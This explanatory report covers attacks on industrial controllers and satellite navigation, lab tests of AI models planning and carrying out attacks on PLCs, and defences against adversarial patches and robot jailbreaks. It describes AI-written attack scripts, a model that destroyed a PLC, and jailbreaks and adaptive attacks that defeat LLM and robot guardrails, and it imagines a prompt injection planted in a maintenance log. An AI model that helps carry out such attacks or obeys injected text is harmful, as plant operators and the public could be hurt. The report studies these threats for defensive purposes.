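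The attackers explored the plant's network for a week, then stopped its programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and locked them with a password. This shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, so the outage was short and customers did not lose heating.

The reset also erased the PLCs' logs, and the attackers had wrecked the controller they came in through. Maintenance was under way that day, so the heating plant's owner first blamed the contractor's engineers and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others; without them, the owner might still blame the contractor. Working out what had happened took more than three months.

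Investigators also disagree about who carried out the attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, while the security firms ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to a different group. ESET named Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

### Disruption through PLCs in 2026

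Since at least March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran has disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at American water, energy and local-government sites. The main public account is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (advisory AA26-097A, 2026), by the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury. The agencies published it in April with a focus on Rockwell controllers, and added Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers in July.

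The attackers looked for PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software. They copied the control programs, altered or deleted parts of them, and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

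These attackers could rewrite the program that raises the alarm, so they did not need to find false readings that fit the plant's equations or fool an anomaly detector. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases. They link the campaign to an earlier one that began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices.

A cruder wave of attacks hit water utilities in late July. In most cases, the attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the town used stored water while workers took manual control of the pump, which restored the flow in a couple of hours. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector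 Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects of the attacks. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and CISA reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices.

The published counts measure different things. As of 30 July, the FBI and EPA knew of incidents reported by utilities in at least seven states. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives CISA's later figure of more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted during the month. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so roughly one in 1,500 was targeted, and not all of those suffered a disruption. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* says there were no confirmed disruptions of the water supply, which is hard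 to reconcile with the FBI's reports unless it means that customers still had running water, as in Braham, where a pump failed but the tank was full.

The US government had not officially attributed the July wave when McLaughlin reported on it in August, although an anonymous expert told her that intelligence pointed to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The July attackers also used a different method from those in AA26-097A, who studied and edited control programs. The same culprit could plausibly be behind both, but the public evidence for this is circumstantial. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a report in The Telegraph that Iranian-backed hackers also forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. The type of plant and the devices involved are unknown.

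The Texas attacks happened earlier, in January 2024. Miller (2024), in *Small Texas town foiled Russian hacker group that attacked its water systems*, reports that a hack made the water system in Muleshoe overflow and that investigators linked it to a Russian hacktivist group. The group had reached the control screen remotely. The US Treasury later said that Muleshoe and nearby Abernathy had together lost tens of thousands of gallons of water. The attackers caused the same kind of overflow as in the water works example, but without falsifying a sensor.

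Nine years after Triton, the FBI and EPA were still reminding utilities to turn the key switch on their controllers to the position that blocks changes. They also suggested private mobile networks as a way to isolate equipment, nine days before CERT Polska published its account of attackers crossing such a network. A private network is better than the open internet only if its owner stops connected devices from contacting one another, and CERT Polska found that many Polish operators had not done this.

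### AI-written scripts and reconnaissance

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It concerns unidentified attackers who use AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers. The attackers search public scanning services for exposed controllers, then try scripts that look like ordinary monitoring tools. The targets include controllers made for safety functions, the kind of equipment that the Triton malware attacked.

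The agencies think this is mainly reconnaissance and preparation. They call it an active threat but, as SecurityWeek points out, describe no high-impact attack. The attackers went beyond reconnaissance by writing data to some controllers as well as reading it. The agencies suggest the attackers may have been testing their tools or preparing to cause damage later.

| Case | What the attackers did | Reported physical effect |
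|---|---|---|
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Searched for targets, tested scripts, read and wrote data | None |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Destroyed remote-control equipment | None, generation continued |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Stopped and locked PLCs | Short shutdown of a turbine and water treatment |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Locked operators out of PLCs | Pressure loss and flooding at some sites |
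| Campaign in AA26-097A, 2026 | Altered control programs, alarms and displays | Operational disruption in a few cases |

The table is a reason not to count the August campaign as an "AI attack on infrastructure" alongside Braham, but also a reason not to dismiss it. At the Polish heating plant, the attackers spent a week on reconnaissance, and the sabotage then took less than five hours. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, calls the August campaign "the first half of an effects operation" and says the rest takes few resources.

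The agencies believe that AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial equipment. Unlike CERT Polska, they do not explain how they recognised AI-written code, and they do not say how long the same attackers would have taken without AI. Measuring how much time AI saves requires controlled tests of AI models. Several specialists told Sabin that AI helps attackers exploit existing weaknesses faster but hasn't fundamentally changed how they get in, and the recorded incidents support this narrower conclusion.

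### Satellite navigation, the sensor attack that is already common

Real attackers usually leave sensors alone, and the main exception is interference with satellite navigation. A receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. These signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them with false timing (spoofing). Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a spoofer that delays one satellite's signal by a millionth of a second makes that satellite seem about 300 metres farther away. An attacker who adjusts several signals together can choose the false position that the receiver calculates.

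OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day that August. Aircraft reported interference to Sweden's transport agency 55 times in 2023 and 733 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025. The tracking company Windward found that interference affected nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. These numbers can't be added together, because some are estimates from tracking data and others depend on crews filing reports.

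Most crews notice the interference and use other instruments. An airliner can navigate by inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and turning, and by radio beacons on the ground. But a false position can set off false warnings that the aircraft is about to hit terrain, and pilots who hear many of these may react too slowly to a real one. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and Windward blamed jamming.

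Drones are affected most, because armies jam them deliberately. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russian electronic warfare was a major cause. The figure covers all losses, including drones that Russian forces shot down or cut off from their pilots by jamming the radio link.

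This attack is common because it avoids the difficulties that make adversarial patches rare. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computers or a copy of a model. Civil satellite signals follow a public standard, so one transmitter affects every ordinary receiver in range, whatever software uses the signal. The attacker usually doesn't need precision either, since making an enemy drone lose its way is as useful as making it land in the wrong place. Many of the affected airliners and ships have no part in the war that led to the interference.

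### What silence about AI attacks proves

None of the industrial attacks above involved an adversarial example, a prompt injection or a backdoor in a learned model. Two other cases come closer to such attacks, and both show that an attacker may need little technique.

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco repeatedly stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This was a hostile act, but it probably wasn't an adversarial example, because the cars may have recognised the obstruction and stopped as their designers intended.

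The same year, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. If the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored pictures, they were similar to a crude adversarial patch. It is not publicly known whether they ever made a missile miss, or whether the missiles used a learned model.

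Even a complete absence of public cases would not prove that nobody has tried a more sophisticated attack. Suppose that investigators notice, correctly explain and publish only 5% of attacks on AI perception. The chance of seeing no public case after *n* independent attacks is

0.95*ⁿ*

which is 60% for 10 attacks and 5% for 60. Under that assumption, silence would be good evidence against hundreds of attacks but weak evidence against a handful.

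The 5% is invented, but there are reasons to think the real figure is low. At the Polish heating plant, the attackers stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password, and the owner still blamed a contractor at first. If an adversarial patch makes a delivery robot hit a trolley, the collision looks like an ordinary mistake. Investigators may have nothing to examine unless the robot saved its camera images, and the manufacturer has little reason to publish what they find. Armies and intelligence services keep their attacks and losses secret.

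Activists want attention, and criminals who demand a ransom have to announce themselves, so silence is fairly strong evidence that neither group uses these methods much. It is much weaker evidence that no state is saving a backdoor for a war.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry, argues that academic research has concentrated on the wrong attacker. Many published attacks calculate a gradient to find the small changes to an input that would increase a model's error fastest. The paper examines phishing pages that got past a commercial detector that used machine learning. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. They wanted to steal passwords and had no interest in finding the smallest change that would fool the detector.

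That evidence comes from websites, where attackers can try thousands of pages with little effort, so it may not apply to machines. But recorded attacks on industrial systems also support the argument. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the July attackers had targeted small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords, which he called "very low-hanging fruit".

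Apruzzese and colleagues also want researchers to include costs in their threat models, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker values success at *V*, has a probability *p* of achieving it, and pays a cost *c*. The expected gain is

*pV* − *c*.

If a successful attack on a plant is worth $100,000 to the attacker, exploiting a default password that works half the time and costs $1,000 to exploit yields an expected profit of $49,000. An attack on the plant's AI that works 30% of the time and costs $20,000 yields an expected $10,000. The AI attack is profitable, but a sensible attacker who can choose only one would use the password. Attacks on the AI would then be missing from the records because an easier option was available, not because they fail.

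The main reply to the paper is that laboratory research is early preparation for what attackers will do once easier methods stop working. If the plant changes its passwords and the chance of getting in that way falls to 5%, the expected gain from the password route drops to $4,000, and the AI attack becomes the better choice.

Attackers do adapt, but they may adapt in ways that have nothing to do with AI. The controller at the Polish heating plant was not exposed to the internet, so the attackers reached it through a private mobile network, where they found another default password. CERT Polska had never seen this route used in a real attack. A plant has many ordinary weaknesses, and attackers will probably exploit many of them before they start training models. AI assistance could even delay that shift, since it also makes ordinary attacks easier.

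Jamming became so effective in Ukraine that manufacturers began fitting drones with software that recognises a target by camera and steers towards it without a satellite signal or a pilot. This gives the enemy a reason to attack the drones' vision, and tyres, nets and painted decoys are cheap things to try first.

The balance could also shift in plants if operators let a language model set the chemical dose. An attacker might then need only to get a sentence into a maintenance log that the model reads. This prompt injection would be one of the easy routes, because it would require no gradient, no copy of the model and perhaps no password.

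## Tests of AI models as attackers of industrial systems

The US agencies that warned about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers did not measure how much AI had helped the attackers. Researchers can measure such help by giving a model an industrial target in a laboratory and recording how far it gets. In these tests, results have ranged from models completing little more than one step in seven to succeeding in every scenario, depending on the task, the age of the model and how much help it had.

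### What an attacker has to know about a plant

Suppose an intruder has reached the SCADA server at the water works and wants to make the tank overflow. The PLC stores the target level in one of hundreds of numbered memory locations, often without a label an outsider would understand. The intruder has to find the right location, work out whether its value is in metres or a percentage, and raise it. The float switch then cuts the pump when the water reaches 3.8 metres, and somebody comes to see what is wrong. To cause an overflow, the intruder would also have needed to know about the switch, which may appear only on a paper drawing.

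This knowledge is rare because plants differ so much. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint says there could be just 12 of a given system in the world. Few criminals would spend months learning a system they could attack only once. Attackers who only want to cause disruption can skip the learning, as those who changed the passwords on American water utilities' controllers did in July 2026. Expertise matters more to attackers who want to cause a particular kind of damage or hide it for weeks.

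AI could supply several parts of that expertise, most obviously by reading technical documents. Harry Thomas, a founder of the industrial security firm Frenos, told Alspach that AI can give hackers knowledge they might once have needed an engineer for. This is plausible, but it rests on his expert judgement rather than a measurement. Also, while a manual explains how a PLC works in general, it doesn't show which valve the PLC drives at a particular site.

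Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a real intrusion in January 2026, in which an attacker broke into the office network of a Mexican water utility and had Claude map the unfamiliar network. Claude correctly identified a server as a gateway to the industrial systems, although it had no industrial context. An intruder who knew only office networks might have overlooked that server. A single case doesn't show how often a model would correctly identify such a gateway.

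### Claude and a programmable logic controller

The security company Forescout published a test of the coding part on 1 September 2026. Its researchers had already written an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code, for one model of PLC. They wanted Claude to adapt the exploit to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer, so they gave Claude the old exploit, a copy of the new PLC's firmware and the new PLC itself to practise on.

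Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of help. The researchers first used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got no further than crashing the PLC. They then switched to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, steered it away from dead ends, corrected false leads and pointed it to the relevant part of the code. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. Computing for that stage cost $535.74, or about $63 an hour, on top of the researcher's pay. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply alone. Daniel dos Santos, the company's head of research, also told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude had not built the exploit entirely autonomously.

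Once Claude's code was running on the PLC, the work went much faster. Claude produced two more working programs in 12 minutes, each making the PLC send a harmless network message. The researchers then asked for a program that would let an attacker control the PLC remotely, and one of Claude's attempts permanently destroyed the device. That might suit an attacker who only wanted to cause damage, but one who wanted to stay hidden would have lost the PLC and alerted its owner.

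Wieczorek told Alspach that an attack on a single organisation now costs "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". Forescout's final stage cost nearly 180 times as much. Both figures can be right, but the $3 figure is a bad guide to the cost of a PLC exploit. Wieczorek was talking about throwaway work in general, and writing code for a PLC without seeing its source code is among the hardest tasks in the field.

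Forescout's result also becomes outdated quickly, because Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and much stronger models followed in April. It is good evidence that this kind of work still required an expert in early 2026, but only weak evidence of how long that will last.

### Plans that nobody carried out

In October 2026, Frenos published the largest test of whether models can plan an industrial attack. The company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The models received information about a potential target and had to work out the steps to a specific objective. Some were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

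| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Best three | Roughly 90% |
| Three that Frenos considers frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had 252, so the margin of error is at most about six percentage points. The lead of the best three models is therefore far too large to be chance, at least on these tasks, but the gap between 31.9% and 36.2% could be. The reason for the lead is less clear, since a model that scores 20% may be unable to plan the attack or may be refusing to, and refusal is much weaker protection than inability. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can rerun the test to find out why some scored lower.

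Frenos sells security products to the companies that such a result would worry. The figures may still be right, but this commercial interest makes it more important to know the models' names and the scoring rules.

Nobody carried out the plans. In the household-robot experiments, 29% to 55% of harmless plans failed in the simulator. A plan to attack a waterworks can fail in the same way if, for example, the target information omits the float switch. The models were also given that information, while a real attacker has to collect it.

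An attacker can ask a model more than once. If attempts are independent, five tries with a model that succeeds 36.2% of the time give an 89% chance of at least one good plan, about the same as one try with the best models. But the attacker then has to pick out a working plan from up to five, which takes the process knowledge the model was supposed to replace. Trying all of them on the real plant would probably alert the operators, and Sabin notes that even a failed attack can disrupt an industrial system.

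### Intrusions in simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses, where a model has to carry out an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one in which attacking an industrial control system takes seven steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest were the first to complete any steps reliably. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best run reached three.

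Low scores on a chain of steps can hide how close a model is to finishing. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of passing each step and stops at its first failure. An average of 1.3 steps then corresponds to *p* = 0.57, and the chance of completing all seven is

0.57⁷ ≈ 2%.

If *p* rises to 0.91, the chance of finishing rises to 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a model that seems far from completing such a range may be only a generation or two away from doing so.

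Models improved quickly on AISI's other range, a 32-step attack on a company's office network. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

The industrial figures stop at February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, so the average of 1.3 steps is probably a poor measure of what the best models can do now.

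A model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and feeds their results back to it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 American and Chinese models. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed the break-in, until a cheap harness closed the gap between it and the other models. Frenos used a relatively simple harness, and Thomas told Sabin that a more capable one could have improved the models' results. The lower scores in the Frenos table may therefore understate what skilled attackers could do with those models.

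AISI's ranges also make an attack easier because they have no active defenders, impose no penalty for setting off alerts, and start the model inside the network.

### Moving real equipment

In October 2026, Booz Allen tested AI models as attackers of physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked, and moved the equipment. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, includes manipulating the equipment in that time, while Townsend says only that manipulating it took minutes.

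The attackers at the smaller Polish heating plant spent a week exploring its network before they stopped the PLCs. AI may be part of the reason the laboratory test went faster, but a laboratory is also smaller than a power company, and intruders who want to stay hidden have reason to go slowly.

| Test | What the AI produced | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Frenos, October 2026 | Complete attack plans, in roughly 90% of attempts by the best three models | Written plan |
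| AISI, models up to February 2026 | At most three of seven steps | Partial intrusion in a simulation |
| Forescout, September 2026 | Working code on one PLC, with much expert help | Control of a real device that ran no process |
| Booz Allen, October 2026 | Movement of equipment in all eight scenarios' laboratory setting | Physical effect in a laboratory |

AI models have therefore produced a physical effect on real equipment, which is a stronger result than a plan or a simulated break-in. Moving a valve is easy for anyone who has reached its PLC, as the intruders in the 2026 campaigns had. Causing serious damage, such as a flood or an explosion, also requires getting past the float switch and the operator who comes to check, and none of these four tests shows a model doing that at a working plant.

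Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in its findings because it sells AI security products. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes a new addition to that product line and reports the company's finding that its countermeasures cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests.

### How much time access limits can buy

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose its customers, watch for misuse and ban users. These controls can't stop people from using an open-weight model with the same abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

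AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI used a different measure and a newer model, so its slightly higher figure doesn't mean the gap has started to widen. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about Claude Mythos moot. That overstates the case, because half a year is long enough to put some useful defences in place.

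Taking a PLC off the public internet or changing its default password usually takes hours or days. Replacing the PLC or updating its firmware may have to wait for a planned shutdown. If a plant shuts down once a year, the chance that a shutdown falls within a given period of 6.5 months is

6.5 / 12 ≈ 54%.

For a plant that shuts down every two years, it is 27%. Access limits therefore give operators enough time to make the simple repairs that would have stopped most of the recorded attacks, but often not enough to install new equipment.

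If the six-to-seven-month lag applied to the April models, open-weight models would match them around October or November 2026. It may take longer, since AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Nobody has published a lag for industrial attacks. In the Frenos tests, the strongest foreign open-weight model did about as well as the best of the three models the company considers frontier, but far worse than three other models that succeeded roughly 90% of the time.

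AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models, and anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its training to refuse. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full run on AISI's office range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

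Slow repairs also give attackers more time to exploit a published security fix, which can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Browsers usually update themselves within days, whereas a plant that waits for its next shutdown could be exposed for months. Forescout found that PLC exploits are harder to write, so the same method may not yet work as well on PLCs.

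### The same skills in defenders' hands

Defenders can use a model to rehearse attacks on their own plant. *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in summer 2025. The laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools the researchers supplied failed, Claude switched to another known technique. Claude Sonnet 4 is now well out of date, so a current model would probably do at least as well.

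The speed matters because defenders want to run the same attack twice, first to find the weakness and then to check that the repair worked. If each run takes weeks, they may never do the second.

Wieczorek sees another use for AI agents in protecting equipment that is too rare for security companies to develop products for. If only 12 copies of a system exist, an agent could adapt a defence to them. Forescout recommends AI for examining firmware, reading security advisories and finding exposed equipment, provided people check the results.

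Defenders have an advantage because they already have the knowledge that attackers find hardest to get. The water works has the drawings that show the float switch, and its engineers can tell whether a model's plan is good. Small utilities may have the drawings but nobody with the time to use them, which is one reason AI companies and others have begun to fund help.

A defender's model can also do damage by mistake. Forescout sees a more immediate risk in an authorised agent taking a wrong action on a physical system than in an agent deciding to attack by itself. Forescout's test used a spare laboratory PLC, but the same error on a controller in service could stop a pump. The Pacific Northwest laboratory avoided this risk by working on a simulation, which most small utilities don't have.

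## How well the defences hold up in tests

Running the same attack before and after a repair shows whether the repair stops that attack. It doesn't show whether the repair would stop someone who had studied it. Defences for AI therefore need to face an adaptive attack, which Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, define as one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Such an attacker typically looks for a pattern that maximises

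harm − *λ* × suspicion

where harm measures how far the machine goes wrong, suspicion measures how strongly the defence reacts, and *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. If *λ* is zero, the attacker ignores the defence, and even a weak defence may look strong.

SAC, a defence published in 2022, uses a second neural network to find and remove the pixels of an adversarial patch. Against ordinary patches, it raised the average score for detecting people from 31 to 61 out of 100, but Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed it with patches designed to defeat it. Defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 of them, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

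Some defences change the AI model itself, while others work far from it, in the brakes or the network. Defences farther from the model depend less on how the attacker fooled it, but they usually prevent fewer kinds of harm.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training shows a model attacked inputs during training, together with the right response. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used it on OpenVLA's visual encoder, the part that turns a camera image into numbers for the rest of the model. They adjusted the encoder to minimise

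½ ‖*E*(*v*) − *E*₀(*v*)‖² + ½ ‖*E*(*v*′) − *E*₀(*v*)‖²

where *E*₀ is the original encoder, *E* the retrained one, *v* a normal image and *v*′ the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the encoder's output for normal images as it was. The second pushes its output for patched images towards the same numbers. The patch kept changing during training, so that the encoder would not learn to ignore just one pattern.

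The table gives average failure rates over four groups of simulated tasks, calculated from the published results.

| Patch in view | Failures before training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise | 47% | 27% |
| Type used in the training | 100% | 66% |
| Older type, not used in the training | 97% | 78% |

The training lowered normal performance by only about 1.5 percentage points. It almost completely removed the harm from random noise, so it taught the model to cope with an unfamiliar object in view. It was much less effective against patches designed to mislead the model, especially the type not used in training. Even with the type used in training, 91% of long tasks still failed.

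Adversarial training has a similar weakness in industrial plants. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to recognise falsified readings from the SWaT water treatment test bed. Classifiers trained on sensor changes of 10% recognised such changes 99% of the time but did no better than chance on changes of 1%. Training on the small changes worked for the large ones too, so defenders should include subtle attacks in the training data. But they can't know how subtle a real attacker will be, and adversarial training doesn't give the kind of guarantee that randomised smoothing does.

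### Filters that clean up the image

An input filter is meant to remove the attack before the image reaches the model. The simplest filters compress or blur the whole image. Wang and colleagues tested both against the patch they later printed for a real robot arm, and *Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes the protection as limited. Stronger blurring might erase the patch, but it would also blur the bottle the arm has to grasp.

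More selective filters look for the patch. The scores below are averages over 11 object detectors, which scored 31 without a filter.

| Filter | Score against ordinary patches | Time per image | Against an attacker who knows the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61 | 0.04 s | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | 77 | 0.07 s | Vulnerable |
| Jedi | 59 | 3.4 s | Relatively robust |
| PAD | 76 | About 30 s | Relatively robust |

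PAD has the best combination of accuracy and robustness, but it takes 30 seconds to process one image, during which a car at 15 metres a second would travel 450 metres. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, which would help an attacker trying to hide a pedestrian.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's robustness to its complex internal model, which makes it hard to calculate how a patch should change to escape detection. An attacker with a better search method might still succeed. Jedi has a sounder basis because it looks for areas with unusually dense, irregular detail, which patches need to work, so an attacker who removes that detail weakens the patch. But Jedi offers much less protection than PAD to begin with.

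Most filters do little against natural-looking patches. With one such patch, the detectors scored 73 whether or not SAC was running. But that patch did fairly little harm compared with a stronger, less natural one, which lowered the score to 37. At least in these tests, attackers had to give up much of a patch's strength to make it look natural.

*RECLAIM* (2026) describes a filter for robots that repeatedly changes parts of the image during a task and compares how each change affects the robot model's attention and its certainty about the next movement. The filter may be vulnerable to patches designed to manipulate the same attention signals.

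### Cross-checks between sensors

A cross-check compares measurements that an attacker would have to falsify in different ways. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested simple lidar spoofing on software that combines lidar with a camera. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three widely used designs. A fourth design remained vulnerable, probably because it reported objects too readily. Nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. CARLO, a specialised lidar defence, did not stop false objects outside the area close in front of the car.

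The obvious adaptive attack on a cross-check between camera and lidar is to fool both sensors with the same false object. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this by inserting a false image and matching lidar points into a car's data, and found that it could compromise the combined perception. The experiment used no attack hardware. A roadside attacker would have to keep two devices synchronised and aimed at a moving car, which would be much harder than editing a file, so cross-checks probably still stop most roadside attackers.

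They have a cost when the car needs both sensors to agree before it brakes. If each sensor independently misses 2% of pedestrians, the car fails to brake for

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

of them, twice as many as with one sensor.

Robot arms allow a different cross-check, because sensors in the joints measure the arm's actual position. Xu and colleagues noticed that patches from three attack methods all looked somewhat like a robot arm, and suggested that the models have become too dependent on the arm's appearance. A patch that exploits this dependence should create a mismatch between the arm's apparent position in the image and the position measured by the joint sensors. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses that mismatch to detect attacks.

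The same paper includes an adaptive test in which the attacker knew the alarm's formula and added it to the patch's objective, as in the expression with *λ*. The attacker struggled to disrupt the robot without setting off the alarm. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only one model, one group of simulated tasks and variants of one attack. The alarm also isn't designed to catch a sign or an altered instruction, either of which can redirect the robot without changing how its arm looks.

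### Checking a robot's plan

If a language model writes the robot's plan, another program can inspect that plan before the robot moves. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, introduced, does this in two stages:

1. A separate language model receives general safety rules, such as not harming anyone, and a map of the objects and places around the robot. It turns them into formal rules for that scene, such as never entering a particular room. It never sees the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't influence it directly.
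2. A conventional program checks the plan against the formal rules and rejects it if it breaks any.

In simulation, automated jailbreaks produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and keep rewriting the request. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests, although with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 8% (95% confidence).

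Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's second stage always enforces the formal rules, but the proof doesn't cover whether the rules are right. In some failures, the language model did not identify a hammer as a possible weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, so a patch that hides a person from the robot's camera could prevent RoboGuard from writing the rule that protects that person.

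A second team has since tested RoboGuard. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) compared it with three other checkers, including their own, RuleGraph. They used 70 purely harmful requests and 97 longer ones, most of which mixed harmless tasks with a harmful one. For mixed requests, the robot had to do the harmless tasks and refuse the harmful one.

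| Checker | Harmful requests let through | Let through when the attacker saw the checker's decisions | Longer requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | Not tested | 0% |
| One language model judging the whole plan | 4.3% | 5.7% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 8.6% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

RoboGuard's rise from 5.7% to 10% is a difference of only three requests out of 70, so it could be chance. The results for longer requests are clearer. One request asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote a rule against switching the oven off, when it should have forbidden switching it on, and the second stage enforced the wrong rule.

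RuleGraph makes and checks a separate plan for each safety rule, then gradually merges the plans, which takes many more calls to a language model. Its 0% result is promising, but it was reported by RuleGraph's own designers, and RoboGuard's designers reported better results for their system than the second team found.

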